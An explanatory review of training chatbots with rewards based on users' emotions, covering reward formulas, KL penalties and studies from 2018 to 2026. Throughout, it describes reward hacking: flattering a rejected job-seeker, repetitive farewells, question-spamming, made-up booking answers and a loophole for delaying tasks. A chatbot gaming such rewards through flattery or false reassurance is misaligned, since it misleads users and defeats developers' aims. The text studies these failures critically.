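# Rewarding chatbots for improving the user's mood, and how such rewards can be gamed

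## How a change in emotion becomes a reward

An emotion reward is a score based on the user's emotion that developers use to train a chatbot. After the chatbot replies, a program estimates how the user feels, and a formula converts the estimate into a score. Training then makes high-scoring replies more frequent. The estimate may come from the user's words, voice or face, from a model that predicts the user's reaction, or from a second program that simulates the user. If the score measures the difference between the user's emotion before and after a reply or a conversation, it is an emotion-change reward.

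The proposal predates today's chatbots. In *Bimodal Speech Emotion Recognition Using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2019), Heusser, Freymuth and colleagues imagined a call centre that tracks anger and annoyance in callers' voices, counts an unhappy reaction as a negative reward, and adjusts its dialogue system slightly before the next calls. They had built the emotion recogniser and written a reward formula, but had not yet used the formula to train a dialogue system.

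Developers turn to emotions partly because users seldom rate anything. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1–3% of users press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings lower satisfaction. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, but *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports hearts on only about 0.1% of messages. Users react more often within the conversation itself. Of the 148,715 multi-turn conversations that *WildFeedback* (2024) covers, about 12.8% contain an expression of dissatisfaction (13,582 conversations) or satisfaction (5,447). Because these percentages variously count users, messages and conversations, they allow only a rough comparison.

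Reactions can also carry information that the text of an answer lacks. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers. A model with access to this data picked the worker's preferred answer 64% of the time, against 55% for a model that had only the text. Han and colleagues trained a chatbot partly with a model that predicts which replies get hearts, and the rate of hearts rose by 28% in a live test. These studies used gaze, mouse movements and button presses rather than emotions, so they support emotion rewards only by analogy. Results with written reactions are less consistent. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that using the content of users' feedback in training helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

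### An upset user and three replies

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot, "Third rejection this month. I really thought I had this one. I feel useless." The policy (the model in training, treated as a rule for choosing the next reply) produces three candidates. Reply A is, "I'm sorry, three in a month is a lot to take. If you paste in the application, we can look for what might be going wrong." Reply B is, "They made a stupid mistake. You were clearly the best candidate, and the next job is as good as yours." Reply C is, "Job searches often involve many rejections. Here are five tips for improving a CV."

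A real user would see only one of these, so the developer would never learn how the user would have reacted to the other two. To compare all three, developers use a user simulator, a model that plays the user during training and may also report how that user feels. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, have their simulator answer every candidate with a next message and an emotion label, then pick one candidate at random to continue the conversation. The simulator in *EIBench* (2026) tracks the strength of the user's negative emotion and the user's attitude towards the chatbot. A turn earns reward if it leaves the user less upset or more willing to engage. The field has long lacked an accepted measure of a simulator's quality, as Patlan, Tripathi and Korde (2021) point out in *A Review of Dialogue Systems*, so it is hard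 to tell whether the simulated job-seeker reacts as a real one would.

### Reading the emotion

When the user is real, the system has to detect their emotion. A language model picks the most likely label for a text message, usually with the earlier conversation as context. Voice recognisers use pitch, loudness and pauses, and face recognisers use frames of video. Many systems combine these channels, and which one is most useful depends on the material. In *From Generative to Discriminative* (2026), a text-only model did worse than every dedicated speech model on IEMOCAP, a collection of dialogues recorded by professional actors. The same model beat every speech baseline on MELD, a set of scenes from the sitcom *Friends*.

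*CLEAR* (Zhu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels the emotion in an utterance using its words and sound, four images of the speaker's face and up to ten earlier utterances. It chose the right label for 76.99% of utterances on IEMOCAP, which has six emotions to choose from, and 70.43% on MELD, which has seven. The MELD figure is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "neutral" would be right for 48.1% of the test utterances. On fear, the system scored only about 40 out of 100 on F1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms.

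A good part of the recogniser's apparent error is disagreement among people about what the emotion was. In *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations*, Ben Khalifa, Bezançon and colleagues (2026) asked four people to relabel 200 utterances from each of four standard datasets, and counted the original label as a fifth opinion. They found strong agreement in only 35% of cases, most of them neutral. When they accepted any label that at least one person had chosen, eight language models scored between 70% and 97%. The disagreement is still a problem for the reward, because training requires a score for ambiguous turns too. The models also share a lean towards neutral or positive labels, which made up roughly four in five of their answers where they agreed with one another. They mostly labelled fear and disgust as more common emotions, so a frightened user may well be scored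 as calm.

Some of the confusions matter more for a reward than for a benchmark. One is mistaking politeness for pleasure. *WildFeedback* counts gratitude, such as "thank you", as a sign of satisfaction, but people also thank a shop assistant who couldn't help them. Another is mistaking sarcasm for praise. If a user answers Reply C with "Great, five tips, just what I needed", the words alone look like a success. Ben Khalifa and colleagues don't report a separate figure for sarcasm, but they found that human labellers disagreed most often when the speaker's intent was unclear and no emotional word settled the matter, which is usually the case with written sarcasm. On one of the datasets, the models' error rates reached about 45–50% for utterances with negations or exclamation marks.

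Expressions also don't always match feelings. *Anger and Sadness Expressions Situated in Both Positive and Negative Contexts* gives the examples of people crying at the birth of a child and smiling when embarrassed. *From seeing to showing*, a neuroscience review, adds that people sometimes display the opposite of what they feel for social reasons. The mismatch varies by emotion. In *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, people's ratings of their own joy correlated with the joy that software measured in their faces, but their ratings of sadness correlated with nothing the software measured. *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews* cites recognition rates for AFFDEX, a face-reading program, of 91% for happy expressions, 35% for sad ones and 1% for fearful ones. A reward based on such a program would reliably reward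 a chatbot for users' smiles but seldom penalize it for their distress.

Face-reading can still be useful. *Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* compares another program, FaceReader, with people's own reports of how pleasant they felt, and reports correlations of 0.46 in one group and 0.87 in the other. The higher correlation is good enough to train on, but the difference between the groups is a reason not to assume that the correlation will always be that high.

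### Five forms of the reward

A recogniser usually outputs a probability for each emotion, and a reward has to be a single number. The bridge is valence: how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, expressed as a number. Write $h_{t-1}$ for the conversation up to the message that the chatbot must answer, $a_t$ for its reply, and $h_t$ for the conversation once the user has reacted. Heusser and colleagues give each emotion $e$ a value $f(e)$, for instance −1 for anger. The user's estimated valence after the reply is then the average of these values, weighted by probability:

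$$v_t = \sum_e f(e)\,P(e \mid h_t)$$

The simplest reward is the user's emotion level after the reply, $r_t = v_t$. An emotion-change reward subtracts the level before the reply, $r_t = v_t - v_{t-1}$. The table shows both rewards for the three replies, using values of +1, 0 and −1 for positive, neutral and negative emotion. The probabilities are illustrative.

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Level | Change |
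|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any reply | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.80 | −0.75 | |
| After Reply A (help) | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | −0.15 | +0.60 |
| After Reply B (flattery) | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.20 | +0.35 | +1.10 |
| After Reply C (tips) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.70 | −0.65 | +0.10 |

Reply B scores highest under both rewards. The two rewards must rank the replies in the same order because all three start from −0.75, and subtracting the same number from three scores cannot change their order. The rewards can disagree when training compares different conversations. Suppose a careless reply lowers a cheerful user from +0.80 to +0.60. The level reward gives that reply +0.60, more than Reply B received and far more than Reply A, while the change reward gives it −0.20. *MICA* (2026), a training method for emotional support dialogue, rejects a level reward because it can score a poor reply too high when the user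 is in a good state and a strong reply too low when the user is in a bad one. Heusser and colleagues choose the change reward for a different reason. Emotions are short but moods linger, so one good joke can make a caller sound happy for several turns, and a level reward would reward the joke again on each of them. Changes, by contrast, add up over a conversation to the difference between the user's final and starting scores.

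Their full formula goes a step further and pays for change beyond what was expected:

$$r_t = (v_t - v_{t-1}) - \hat{d}_t$$

Here $\hat{d}_t$ is the change that a separate estimator predicts for the turn. The aim is to avoid penalizing a system for unhappiness that anyone delivering the same bad news would have caused. If people who write such a message typically recover by 0.20 whatever the reply, Reply A earns +0.40, Reply B earns +0.90, and Reply C earns −0.10, so the tips now count as slightly worse than a typical reply.

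Feng and colleagues compare each reply with its rivals instead. For candidate $i$ their "emotion advantage" is

$$r_t^{(i)} = \frac{v_t^{(i)} - \text{mean}(v_t)}{\text{sd}(v_t)}$$

with the mean and standard deviation taken over all candidates for the same turn. Their simulator returns one label per reply, worth +1, 0 or −1. In the example Reply B would count as positive, Reply A as neutral and Reply C as negative, which gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Reply A, the honest offer of help, gets no encouragement at all, because something more pleasant was on the table. When every candidate leaves the user with the same valence, the formula has nothing to divide by, and Feng and colleagues discard the turn.

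All of these need a reaction from a real or simulated person. The last form instead uses the predicted next emotion as the reward, $r_t = \hat{v}(h_{t-1}, a_t)$, where $\hat{v}$ is a model that predicts the user's valence from the conversation and the proposed reply. The heart model of Han and colleagues is similar. They trained it on a million examples from Meta AI's traffic to estimate the probability that a reply will receive a heart. Over ten successive versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts that users gave. But none of those versions had been trained directly on hearts, and a predictor that ranks ordinary chatbots well may do worse once a policy is trained to maximize its score.

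Whichever form the developer chooses, the number enters training in much the same way. An algorithm raises the probability of replies that scored better than expected and lowers that of the others, a little at a time and over a great many conversations. Most developers also add a KL penalty, a term that keeps the policy's replies statistically close to those of the model it started from. The policy $\pi$ then maximises

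$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the distance from it and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. The policy will probably never meet this job-seeker again. What it carries over to other users is whatever Reply B has in common with other high scorers: praise, certainty, and blame for people who are not in the conversation.

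### When the score rises and the user is no better off

Reward hacking means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true objective that developers care about from the proxy they can compute. Early in training, the two tend to rise together. Strong optimisation then pushes the chatbot towards replies that were rare in the proxy's own training data, and there the proxy can rise while the objective falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Han and colleagues saw this happen with hearts, which users often give to end a conversation warmly. Under heavy training on hearts, the model began to repeat farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

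Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating the user beyond what the facts or the user's interests support. Reply B is sycophantic because the chatbot knows nothing about the other candidates. Wang and colleagues list sycophancy and inflated politeness among the surface features that training amplifies because they are easier to produce than better answers. Affective manipulation is influencing someone through their emotions in ways that bypass their judgement or work against their interests. A chatbot would be doing this if it told the job-seeker that nobody else understands her and she kept coming back for comfort as a result, even if it never praised her. A chatbot can be sycophantic or manipulative without intending to be, if its training score favours the behaviour.

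A rising emotion score can hide three different failures, and Reply B could produce any of them.

**The detector is wrong.** The user answers "haha, thanks, you're sweet" out of courtesy, and the measured valence rises even though the user feels as bad as before. Better detection would help, as would comparing the detector's output with users' own reports of how they feel.

**The feeling is real but brief.** The user cheers up for the evening, but the effect is gone by morning. The detector reads the user's mood correctly, but too early to show that the improvement doesn't last. Measuring later would help, but by then much else has affected the user, most of it unrelated to the reply. Han and colleagues caution that very long-term signals, such as whether users return, are much harder to model than hearts.

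**The user really does feel better, but because of something false or harmful.** She believes that the employers were fools, feels better for weeks, and sends the same flawed application to the next one. Her valence is high at every measurement and every measurement is correct, so better detection or timing won't reveal the problem. Finding it requires checking something other than emotion, such as whether the reply was true or what happened to the user afterwards. Han and colleagues found a version of this problem with refusals. Users tend not to give hearts to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse, and the heart model learned to give some valid refusals lower scores. Filtering the training data barely helped. The team relied on separate rewards for safety and helpfulness to limit the damage, and the scores on both fell as they gave hearts more weight in training.

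## Chatbots of 2019 to 2021 trained on their users' sentiment

Robots for children were among the early machines to adapt to a user's mood. Leite, Pereira and colleagues (2012) gave the iCat, a robot chess companion, a model of the child's feelings that combined camera images with the state of the game, and adapted the robot's empathic responses to each child. If a child who had lost an important piece cheered up after an encouraging remark, the robot was supposed to encourage that child more often. Gordon, Spaulding and colleagues (2016), in *Affective Personalization of a Social Robot Tutor for Children’s Second Language Skills*, used the child's facial expressions to compute a training reward. Their robot, Tega, played a language game on a tablet with the child, while software estimated the child's valence (how positive the child's mood was) and engagement and combined them into one score.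 Valence rose significantly compared with that of children whose robot did not adapt. New Atlas reported that a yawn or a sad face from the robot could immediately lower a child's engagement or happiness. Since valence was part of the reward, its rise shows that the training worked, but not that the children learned more words. These robots chose among motivational strategies, whereas a chatbot that composes its own sentences has far more ways to earn a reward, including some that nobody planned.

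One early chatbot reward depended on the tone of the chatbot's own messages, not on how the other side reacted to them. In *Exploring Implicit Feedback for Open Domain Conversation Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2018) let two chatbots talk to each other and rewarded positive sentiment and a positive stance in what they wrote, with a further term to discourage stalemates. In a sample conversation that opens with a neutral question, the two soon exchange lines such as "You're the best!" and "I like you too." Three judges then held 25 conversations with each of two chatbots. They rated their satisfaction at 2.30 out of 4 for the chatbot trained with these terms and 1.97 for one trained without them. The judges apparently liked the friendliness, though three people are a very small panel.

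### Predicting the next reaction

In *HappyBot*, Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) based the reward on the user's answer instead of the chatbot's own sentence. They reasoned that an empathetic reply should improve how the user feels, so they scored each reply by the sentiment they expected in the user's next message. Sentiment here means only how positive or negative a text sounds.

Shin and colleagues built the score in two stages. They first fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, to tell positive from negative text, using film reviews and EmpatheticDialogues, a collection of conversations in which one person describes an emotional experience and another responds. This classifier was right about 91% of the time. They then used it to label the users' messages in dialogues, and trained another BERT model to predict each label from the conversation before that message. The predictor matched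 the classifier's label about 71% of the time. Because the classifier is sometimes wrong, the predictor would match the true sentiment only about 67% of the time, assuming there are two labels and the two models err independently.

In training, the chatbot writes a reply of $T$ words and the predictor's score for that reply becomes the reward $R$. The loss for the reward is

$$L_{\mathrm{RL}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(R - \hat{R}_t\right)\log P(w_t)$$

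where $P(w_t)$ is the probability that the chatbot gave to the word it chose, and $\hat{R}_t$ is the reward that a simple linear model expected at that point. Lowering this loss makes the words of a better-than-expected reply more probable. A chatbot that trains on such a loss alone tends to become hard to read, so Shin and colleagues mixed it with the ordinary loss for imitating human replies:

$$L_{\mathrm{mixed}} = \lambda L_{\mathrm{RL}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\mathrm{MLE}}$$

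They set $\lambda$ to 0.25, which leaves three quarters of the weight on imitation. Three online workers then rated replies in each of 50 dialogues on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Empathy | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.01 | 3.17 | 2.97 |
| Rewarded for its own positive sentiment | 3.18 | 3.19 | 3.14 |
| Rewarded for the user's predicted sentiment | 3.33 | 3.59 | 3.33 |
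| Human replies | 3.65 | 3.75 | 3.72 |

The trained chatbot closed about half of the gap in empathy between the baseline and human replies. But the chatbot in the second row, which learned only to sound positive, achieved more than half of that gain. Predicting the user's reaction made a clearer difference to relevance. When someone described freezing as their turn came to board a roller coaster, the chatbot with the simpler reward answered, "That sounds like a lot of fun!" HappyBot answered, "I bet you were scared." Shin and colleagues give no margins of error, and each figure is based on 150 ratings, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

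Training involved no user reactions. The raters read other people's conversations and judged whether the reply showed an understanding of the speaker's feelings. The experiment is decent evidence that the replies looked more empathetic to a reader, but it provides no evidence about whether anyone felt better.

A predictor that is wrong 29% of the time is easier for a policy to exploit if its mistakes are systematic, because random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of replies. For example, cheerful messages would often follow congratulations in the training data, because people congratulate those who have good news and are already cheerful. If the predictor's score depends on the congratulation instead of the news, the policy can raise that score by congratulating everyone, including the job-seeker with three rejections.

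The 71% figure can't rule this out. A predictor could reach it largely from the user's side of the conversation, since somebody describing a wonderful holiday will probably still sound happy one message later. The policy can change only its reply, so training depends on how well the predictor judges the effect of different replies to the same message, which Shin and colleagues did not test separately. They report no exploits, and the heavy weight on imitation makes blatant ones unlikely. They also don't report how far training raised the predicted sentiment, which would have shown how strongly the policy was optimized against the predictor.

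### Simulating the reaction

HappyBot had only a predicted score, and Jhan, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *CheerBots*, wanted a reaction that a developer could read. They trained a version of GPT, an early OpenAI language model, on the speakers' side of EmpatheticDialogues and gave it a description of the speaker's situation. This user simulator writes what the speaker might say next. Later systems, such as RLVER, use a large language model to simulate the user.

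A CheerBot works in steps. A detector names the emotion in the user's message. The policy chooses an emotion for the reply, and a response generator then either retrieves a stored human reply with that emotion or writes a new one. The simulator answers, and the exchange continues for three rounds. The reward is the valence of the simulated speaker's last message minus that of the opening message:

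$$R = V(\text{last reaction}) - V(\text{first message})$$

This reward measures how the user's emotion changes over a whole conversation. Training adjusts only the choice of emotion and leaves the response generator fixed. At worst, the policy can learn to choose the wrong emotion, but it cannot learn to write strange sentences.

The detector picked the right emotion 60% of the time from a set of 29, which Jhan and colleagues had cut from 32 by merging near-duplicates. Many of its mistakes barely affect the reward, because confusing "furious" with "angry", for example, hardly changes the valence. More strangely, "joyful" has a valence of 0.85 but "afraid" only −0.12, so a frightened speaker counts as nearly neutral.

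For the best version, which retrieved its replies, training raised the average reward over three rounds from 0.13 to 0.32. The starting value was above zero, so the simulated speakers cheered up somewhat even with an untrained policy. If the reward had subtracted this expected change, as Heusser and colleagues proposed for their call centre, the gain would have been about 0.19.

Before this training, the policy spread its choices fairly evenly over the emotions. Afterwards it chose a few, such as joyful, proud and caring, more often than the rest. Jhan and colleagues had expected this, but they also report that accuracy fell from 65% to 25% on a test in which the chatbot must find the actual human reply among 100 candidates. They explain that the policy now chose emotions that raise the speaker's valence over emotions that fit the conversation. The test is strict, because many replies can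 suit the same message, but a fall of 40 points means that the policy often chose an emotion that the human listener had not.

Readers liked the result anyway. Jhan and colleagues collected 249 questionnaires from students at National Taiwan University. The best CheerBot scored 3.65 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.33 for the same system before reward training and 3.51 for the original human replies. When students compared the two, they preferred the CheerBot's reply 48% of the time and the human reply 33%. The CheerBot also used sentences that people had written, so its advantage came from choosing them differently.

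One example suggests how the CheerBot chose its replies. A speaker says they felt unprepared for a job interview. The human listener asks whether they got the job, and the speaker says no. The CheerBot instead replies, "Maybe it went better than you thought!", and adds that the day was at least good experience. The speaker thanks it for the encouragement. A reward for final minus initial valence favours the reassurance, because a question about bad news tends to produce a sad answer. But a friend who wanted to help would probably need to ask about the outcome. The questionnaires also showed the speaker's reaction, so the students may have rewarded improvements in mood too.

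Some of the comfort was also untrue. In a sample chat, a user says they failed a computer science exam, and the CheerBot replies that it once got a B in the subject. Presumably a person wrote that line about their own studies, but it is false when a chatbot says it, and neither the reward nor the questionnaire measured whether replies were true. Jhan and colleagues worry more about deliberate misuse, because anyone who reversed the sign of the reward could train a chatbot to make people angry, sad or anxious.

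### Rewards from logged conversations

Researchers at MIT trained chatbots on reactions from real people. For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots on a website and logged 14,232 pairs of user messages and replies. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the work with 45,179 pairs, after filtering out profanity, invalid entries and one-character messages. Meta later collected reactions from a public deployment of BlenderBot.

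The team computed the rewards after the conversations had ended, so it could try many rewards on the same logs. To measure sentiment, it used DeepMoji, a model trained on Twitter data to predict which emoji goes with a text. DeepMoji gives a probability for each of 64 emojis. Like Heusser and colleagues, the researchers turned the probabilities into a valence using hand-picked values, but they assigned these values to emojis instead of emotions. They detected laughter by counting "ha" in the user's answer, and in 2020 they also counted "lol". They also rewarded a move from negative to positive sentiment, based on whether the user's most positive moment in the conversation came after the most negative one.

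The full reward mixed these with other signals. The table gives the weights, with closely related signals added together.

| Signal | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| User's sentiment | 0.142 | 0.10 |
| Move from negative to positive sentiment | 0.142 | |
| User's laughter | 0.153 | 0.10 |
| Length of the user's answers | 0.148 | |
| Length of the conversation | 0.120 | |
| Similarity between message and reply | 0.138 | 0.30 |
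| Chatbot asks a question | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| Chatbot's own sentiment | | 0.10 |
| Chatbot avoids repetition | | 0.30 |

Signals of the user's emotion made up 44% of the weight in 2019 and 20% in 2020. The researchers chose the 2020 signals by comparing 30 candidates across replies with positive, neutral and negative votes from the website's users. Among the signals taken from the user's answer, sentiment and laughter tracked the votes. So did the chatbot's own sentiment, low repetition, and similarity between message and reply. Longer conversations did not go with more upvotes, which is evidence against treating time spent chatting as a sign of satisfaction.

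The 2020 set of rewards omits the one for a move to positive sentiment, which was a crude measure of improvement. A chatbot could in principle earn that reward by upsetting a user and then consoling them, since only the order of the low and high points counts. The CheerBots formula doesn't reward this, because a fall and an equal recovery add up to zero. In the 2019 tests, a chatbot trained only on the reward for moving to positive sentiment received a total rating of 13.6 on a scale from 5 to 35, and one trained only on the level of user sentiment received 15.4. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak evidence for rewarding levels rather than changes.

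### The KL penalty

Jaques and colleagues trained on logs alone because a chatbot that learns live from strangers can pick up abuse. Their method, Q-learning, estimates the total future reward of each word the chatbot might write next, using the highest estimate among the words that could follow it. But in any given context, the logs contain no example of most of the 20,000 words in the vocabulary, so many of the estimates are guesses, and some are much too high. Taking the maximum selects these overestimates, and training on logs alone provides no new conversations to correct them.

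The main remedy was the KL penalty on distance from the starting model. For a conversation $h$ and a reply $a$, the distance is the average difference in log-probability between the two models, over replies that the policy writes:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\pi(a\mid h) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)\right]$$

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, each given the words before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the objective $\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ becomes

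$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r(a) + \beta\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(w_k\mid h,w_{<k}) - \log\pi(w_k\mid h,w_{<k})\Big)\right]$$

The penalty now applies word by word. Its first term favours words that are likely under the starting model, which keeps the language realistic. The second discourages the policy from putting too much probability on any one word, and so discourages repetition.

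For a single reply, the objective also has an exact solution. It can be rewritten as $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, where

$$\pi^*(a\mid h) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid h)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$$

and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A KL distance is never negative and is zero only when the two models agree, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. It takes the starting model and multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that depends on its reward. Jaques and colleagues divide the reward by a constant instead of multiplying the penalty, which has the same effect, and their constant corresponds to $\beta = 2$.

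In the job-seeker example, the change rewards were 0.60 for offering help, 1.10 for flattery and 0.10 for tips. If the starting model gives these replies 30%, 10% and 60% of the time, the share of flattery rises from 10% to 14% with $\beta = 2$ and to 78% with $\beta = 0.2$. With no penalty, the policy always flatters. With any penalty, a reply that the starting model would never write stays at zero. The penalty therefore protects well against nonsense, but it only slows the drift toward flattery, which is fluent and ordinary.

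Without the penalty, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 words, producing lines such as "where did you say to me?" Asking questions earned the only reward that didn't require the user's cooperation. Jaques and colleagues had given half a point for a question word and half for a question mark, and they call this reward easily exploitable. They also tried letting the starting model propose words and then picking the one with the highest estimated reward. This produced nearly random text because the estimates had become unrealistic.

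With the penalty, the chatbots wrote plausible sentences, and all the models trained on users' reactions shifted noticeably towards cheerful and supportive language. The chatbot trained only to make users laugh became the most supportive and cheerful of all. The researchers measured the shift afterwards with lists of phrases. The supportive list includes "you're right", "you'll be fine" and "I'm in the same boat", and in 2020 they added a list of compliments, such as "you are beautiful". These lists include agreement, reassurance without grounds and false claims to share the user's situation, but the researchers present the phrases as a change of tone and do not discuss sycophancy.

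### What users thought of the trained chatbots

Both papers tested the chatbots on new people. The 2019 paper had 90 paid online workers chat with them and rate quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy from 1 to 7. The best version with a KL penalty received a total of 14.7 out of 35, compared with 11.9 for the basic version without one. The 2020 paper had 80 workers take part in longer chats. The next table gives each chatbot's total rating, its votes and a score for the positive reactions it drew. Votes and reactions are in standard deviations from the average.

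| | Total rating | Votes | Positive reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no reward training | 16.0 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Reward training, KL penalty, first version | 12.2 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Reward training, KL penalty, second version | 11.3 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Reward training, no KL penalty | 8.7 | −0.16 | 0.01 |

The KL penalty clearly helped, but the starting model still scored higher than every version trained from it. Reward training made users sound happier and laugh more, as intended, but their ratings and votes went down. The 2019 paper mentions in a footnote that ratings had not improved over the starting model. The appendix of the 2020 paper gives the starting model's score as 18.6, almost four points above the best version trained on the full reward.

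Jaques and colleagues blame repetition. The largest gap was in diversity, where the starting model scored 4.05 and the two penalized versions scored 2.65 and 2.30. The researchers suspect that, with so little data, the chatbots settled on the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in the logs. The chatbots became repetitive even though 30% of the reward was for avoiding repetition. The models were also small by later standards, with about 77 million parameters and a memory of five messages, so a modern chatbot might not become as repetitive.

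Because the full reward mixed eight signals, the fall in ratings can't be attributed to the emotion reward alone. Chatbots trained on a single signal allow a cleaner comparison. In the 2019 series, the one trained on user sentiment scored highest, at 15.4, compared with 13.0 for one trained on votes. Jaques and colleagues concluded that users' reactions are a more practical training signal than votes, which few people cast. That lead disappeared in 2020, when user sentiment scored 14.4 and votes 14.5. The best single reward that year was the one for avoiding repetition, at 15.5. None of these chatbots scored higher than its starting model in either series, though some of the 2020 differences are within the margin of error.

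The chatbot trained only to sound positive itself poses the biggest problem for emotion rewards. In 2020 it drew the most positive reactions of the eight single-signal chatbots but received the lowest total rating, 12.1. Users may have reacted positively partly out of courtesy. In a sample chat with one of the penalized models, the chatbot wishes the user a great day and the user answers, "oh thank you that's very sweet of you".

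## Booking and information systems that combine emotion with task success

In open conversation, developers must judge whether a reply helped mostly from the user's reactions. With booking and information systems, they can also check whether the task succeeded, because the user wants something specific, such as a train from Cambridge to Stansted Airport on Saturday after 14:15. A program can compare the system's answer with the request and the timetable, and the result doesn't depend on how pleasant the conversation was.

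*Towards Emotionally Intelligent Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Feng, 2026) contrasts small talk, where people openly share feelings about their own lives, with booking conversations, where feelings such as urgency and relief follow the progress of the task. A user who sounds annoyed has probably run into a mistake. Emotion is therefore attractive as an additional reward, because task success is measured only at the end of the conversation and doesn't show which of a dozen replies contributed to it.

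Rewarding emotion can't replace checking task success, though. In *Emotionally Intelligent Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared 13 systems in conversations with a simulated user. One chatbot had no access to the database and often made up answers that sounded helpful. It completed only 20.5% of tasks, the fewest of any system, but left the simulated user in the second-best mood, so a reward based on emotion alone would have ranked it near the top.

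### A bus service that scored its users' mood

Shi and Yu (2018), in *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems*, were early to combine the two signals. Their system asks where the user is leaving from, where they are going and when, and then looks up a bus. The basic reward is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 20 & \text{if the task succeeds}\\ -10 & \text{if it fails}\\ -1 & \text{for every other turn}\end{cases}$$

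The charge of 1 per turn encourages the system to finish quickly. In the emotional version, Shi and Yu replace this charge, on many turns, with a score for the user's sentiment:

$$r_t = -5P(\text{negative}) - P(\text{neutral}) + 10P(\text{positive})$$

This formula has a loophole because a system that can keep its users amused could earn more reward by delaying the timetable. If the detector gives probabilities of 0.1 for negative, 0.4 for neutral and 0.5 for positive, the turn earns −0.5 − 0.4 + 5 = 4.1. Five such turns earn 20.5, slightly more than the reward for finding the bus.

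Discounting weakens the incentive to delay success but doesn't remove it. Shi and Yu multiplied rewards by 0.9 for each turn of delay, so postponing a success by one turn reduces its reward by 2 points, less than the 4.1 that a pleasant turn adds. They also limited conversations to 15 turns, but a policy that chatted pleasantly for 14 turns and succeeded on the last would still score about 36 points after discounting, compared with 20 for succeeding immediately.

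In the experiment, all three versions of the sentiment reward made conversations shorter, and the best one raised task success from 92.4% to 94.3%. It also sped up learning. After about 5,000 training conversations, the system with this reward succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 55% for the system with the basic reward.

The loophole went unused mainly because the system couldn't joke or compliment the user. It could choose among only five actions, all of which asked for a detail or gave information. Shi and Yu had also trained the detector on very few positive examples. Of the 517 labelled turns, taken from real conversations with a bus service, 253 were negative, 254 neutral and only 10 positive.

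The simulated user made a positive score even less likely. Its sentiment came from eight features that counted interruptions, repetitions, restarts and uses of the telephone-style buttons, which people tend to press when speech recognition fails. If none of these occurred, the turn scored −1 as before, so the formula with the +10 applied only when there was some sign of trouble. If the detector's probabilities matched the shares of labels in the training data, the formula would give about −2.7 per turn. In one sample conversation, asking for the destination a second time scored −4.01.

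In practice, the sentiment reward mostly penalised the system for annoying people, and a system can reduce such penalties by asking fewer questions. The best version added penalties of 2.5 for some repeated questions and 1 for interruptions. When Shi and Yu raised the repetition penalty to 10, success fell sharply. They did not try a larger flat penalty per turn, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from information about mood and how much from a stronger incentive to be brief. They also tested these rewards only on simulated users. A chatbot that wrote its own sentences, with a detector that could recognise pleasure, might well learn to game the reward.

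### Allowing for bad news

One of Shi and Yu's sample conversations ends with the system telling the user that no result matches the request. The system earns the full 20 points because this is the correct answer for a place the service doesn't cover. The user's disappointment doesn't lower the score, since the final turn is scored only on success. If the conversation continued and the user's next reaction counted, the system could lose points for answering honestly.

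The call-centre proposal by Heusser and colleagues avoids penalising a system for truthful bad news by subtracting the expected emotional change from the reward. Suppose the system tells a user that the last bus has gone, and the probability that the user is angry rises from 0.1 to 0.6. If anger has a value of −1 and all other emotions 0, a reward based only on the change in emotion gives −0.5 for telling the truth. If the expected rise in anger was also 0.5, subtracting the expected change brings the reward to zero. If the system also mentions a night bus and anger rises only to 0.3, the reply earns +0.3 because the useful information softened the news.

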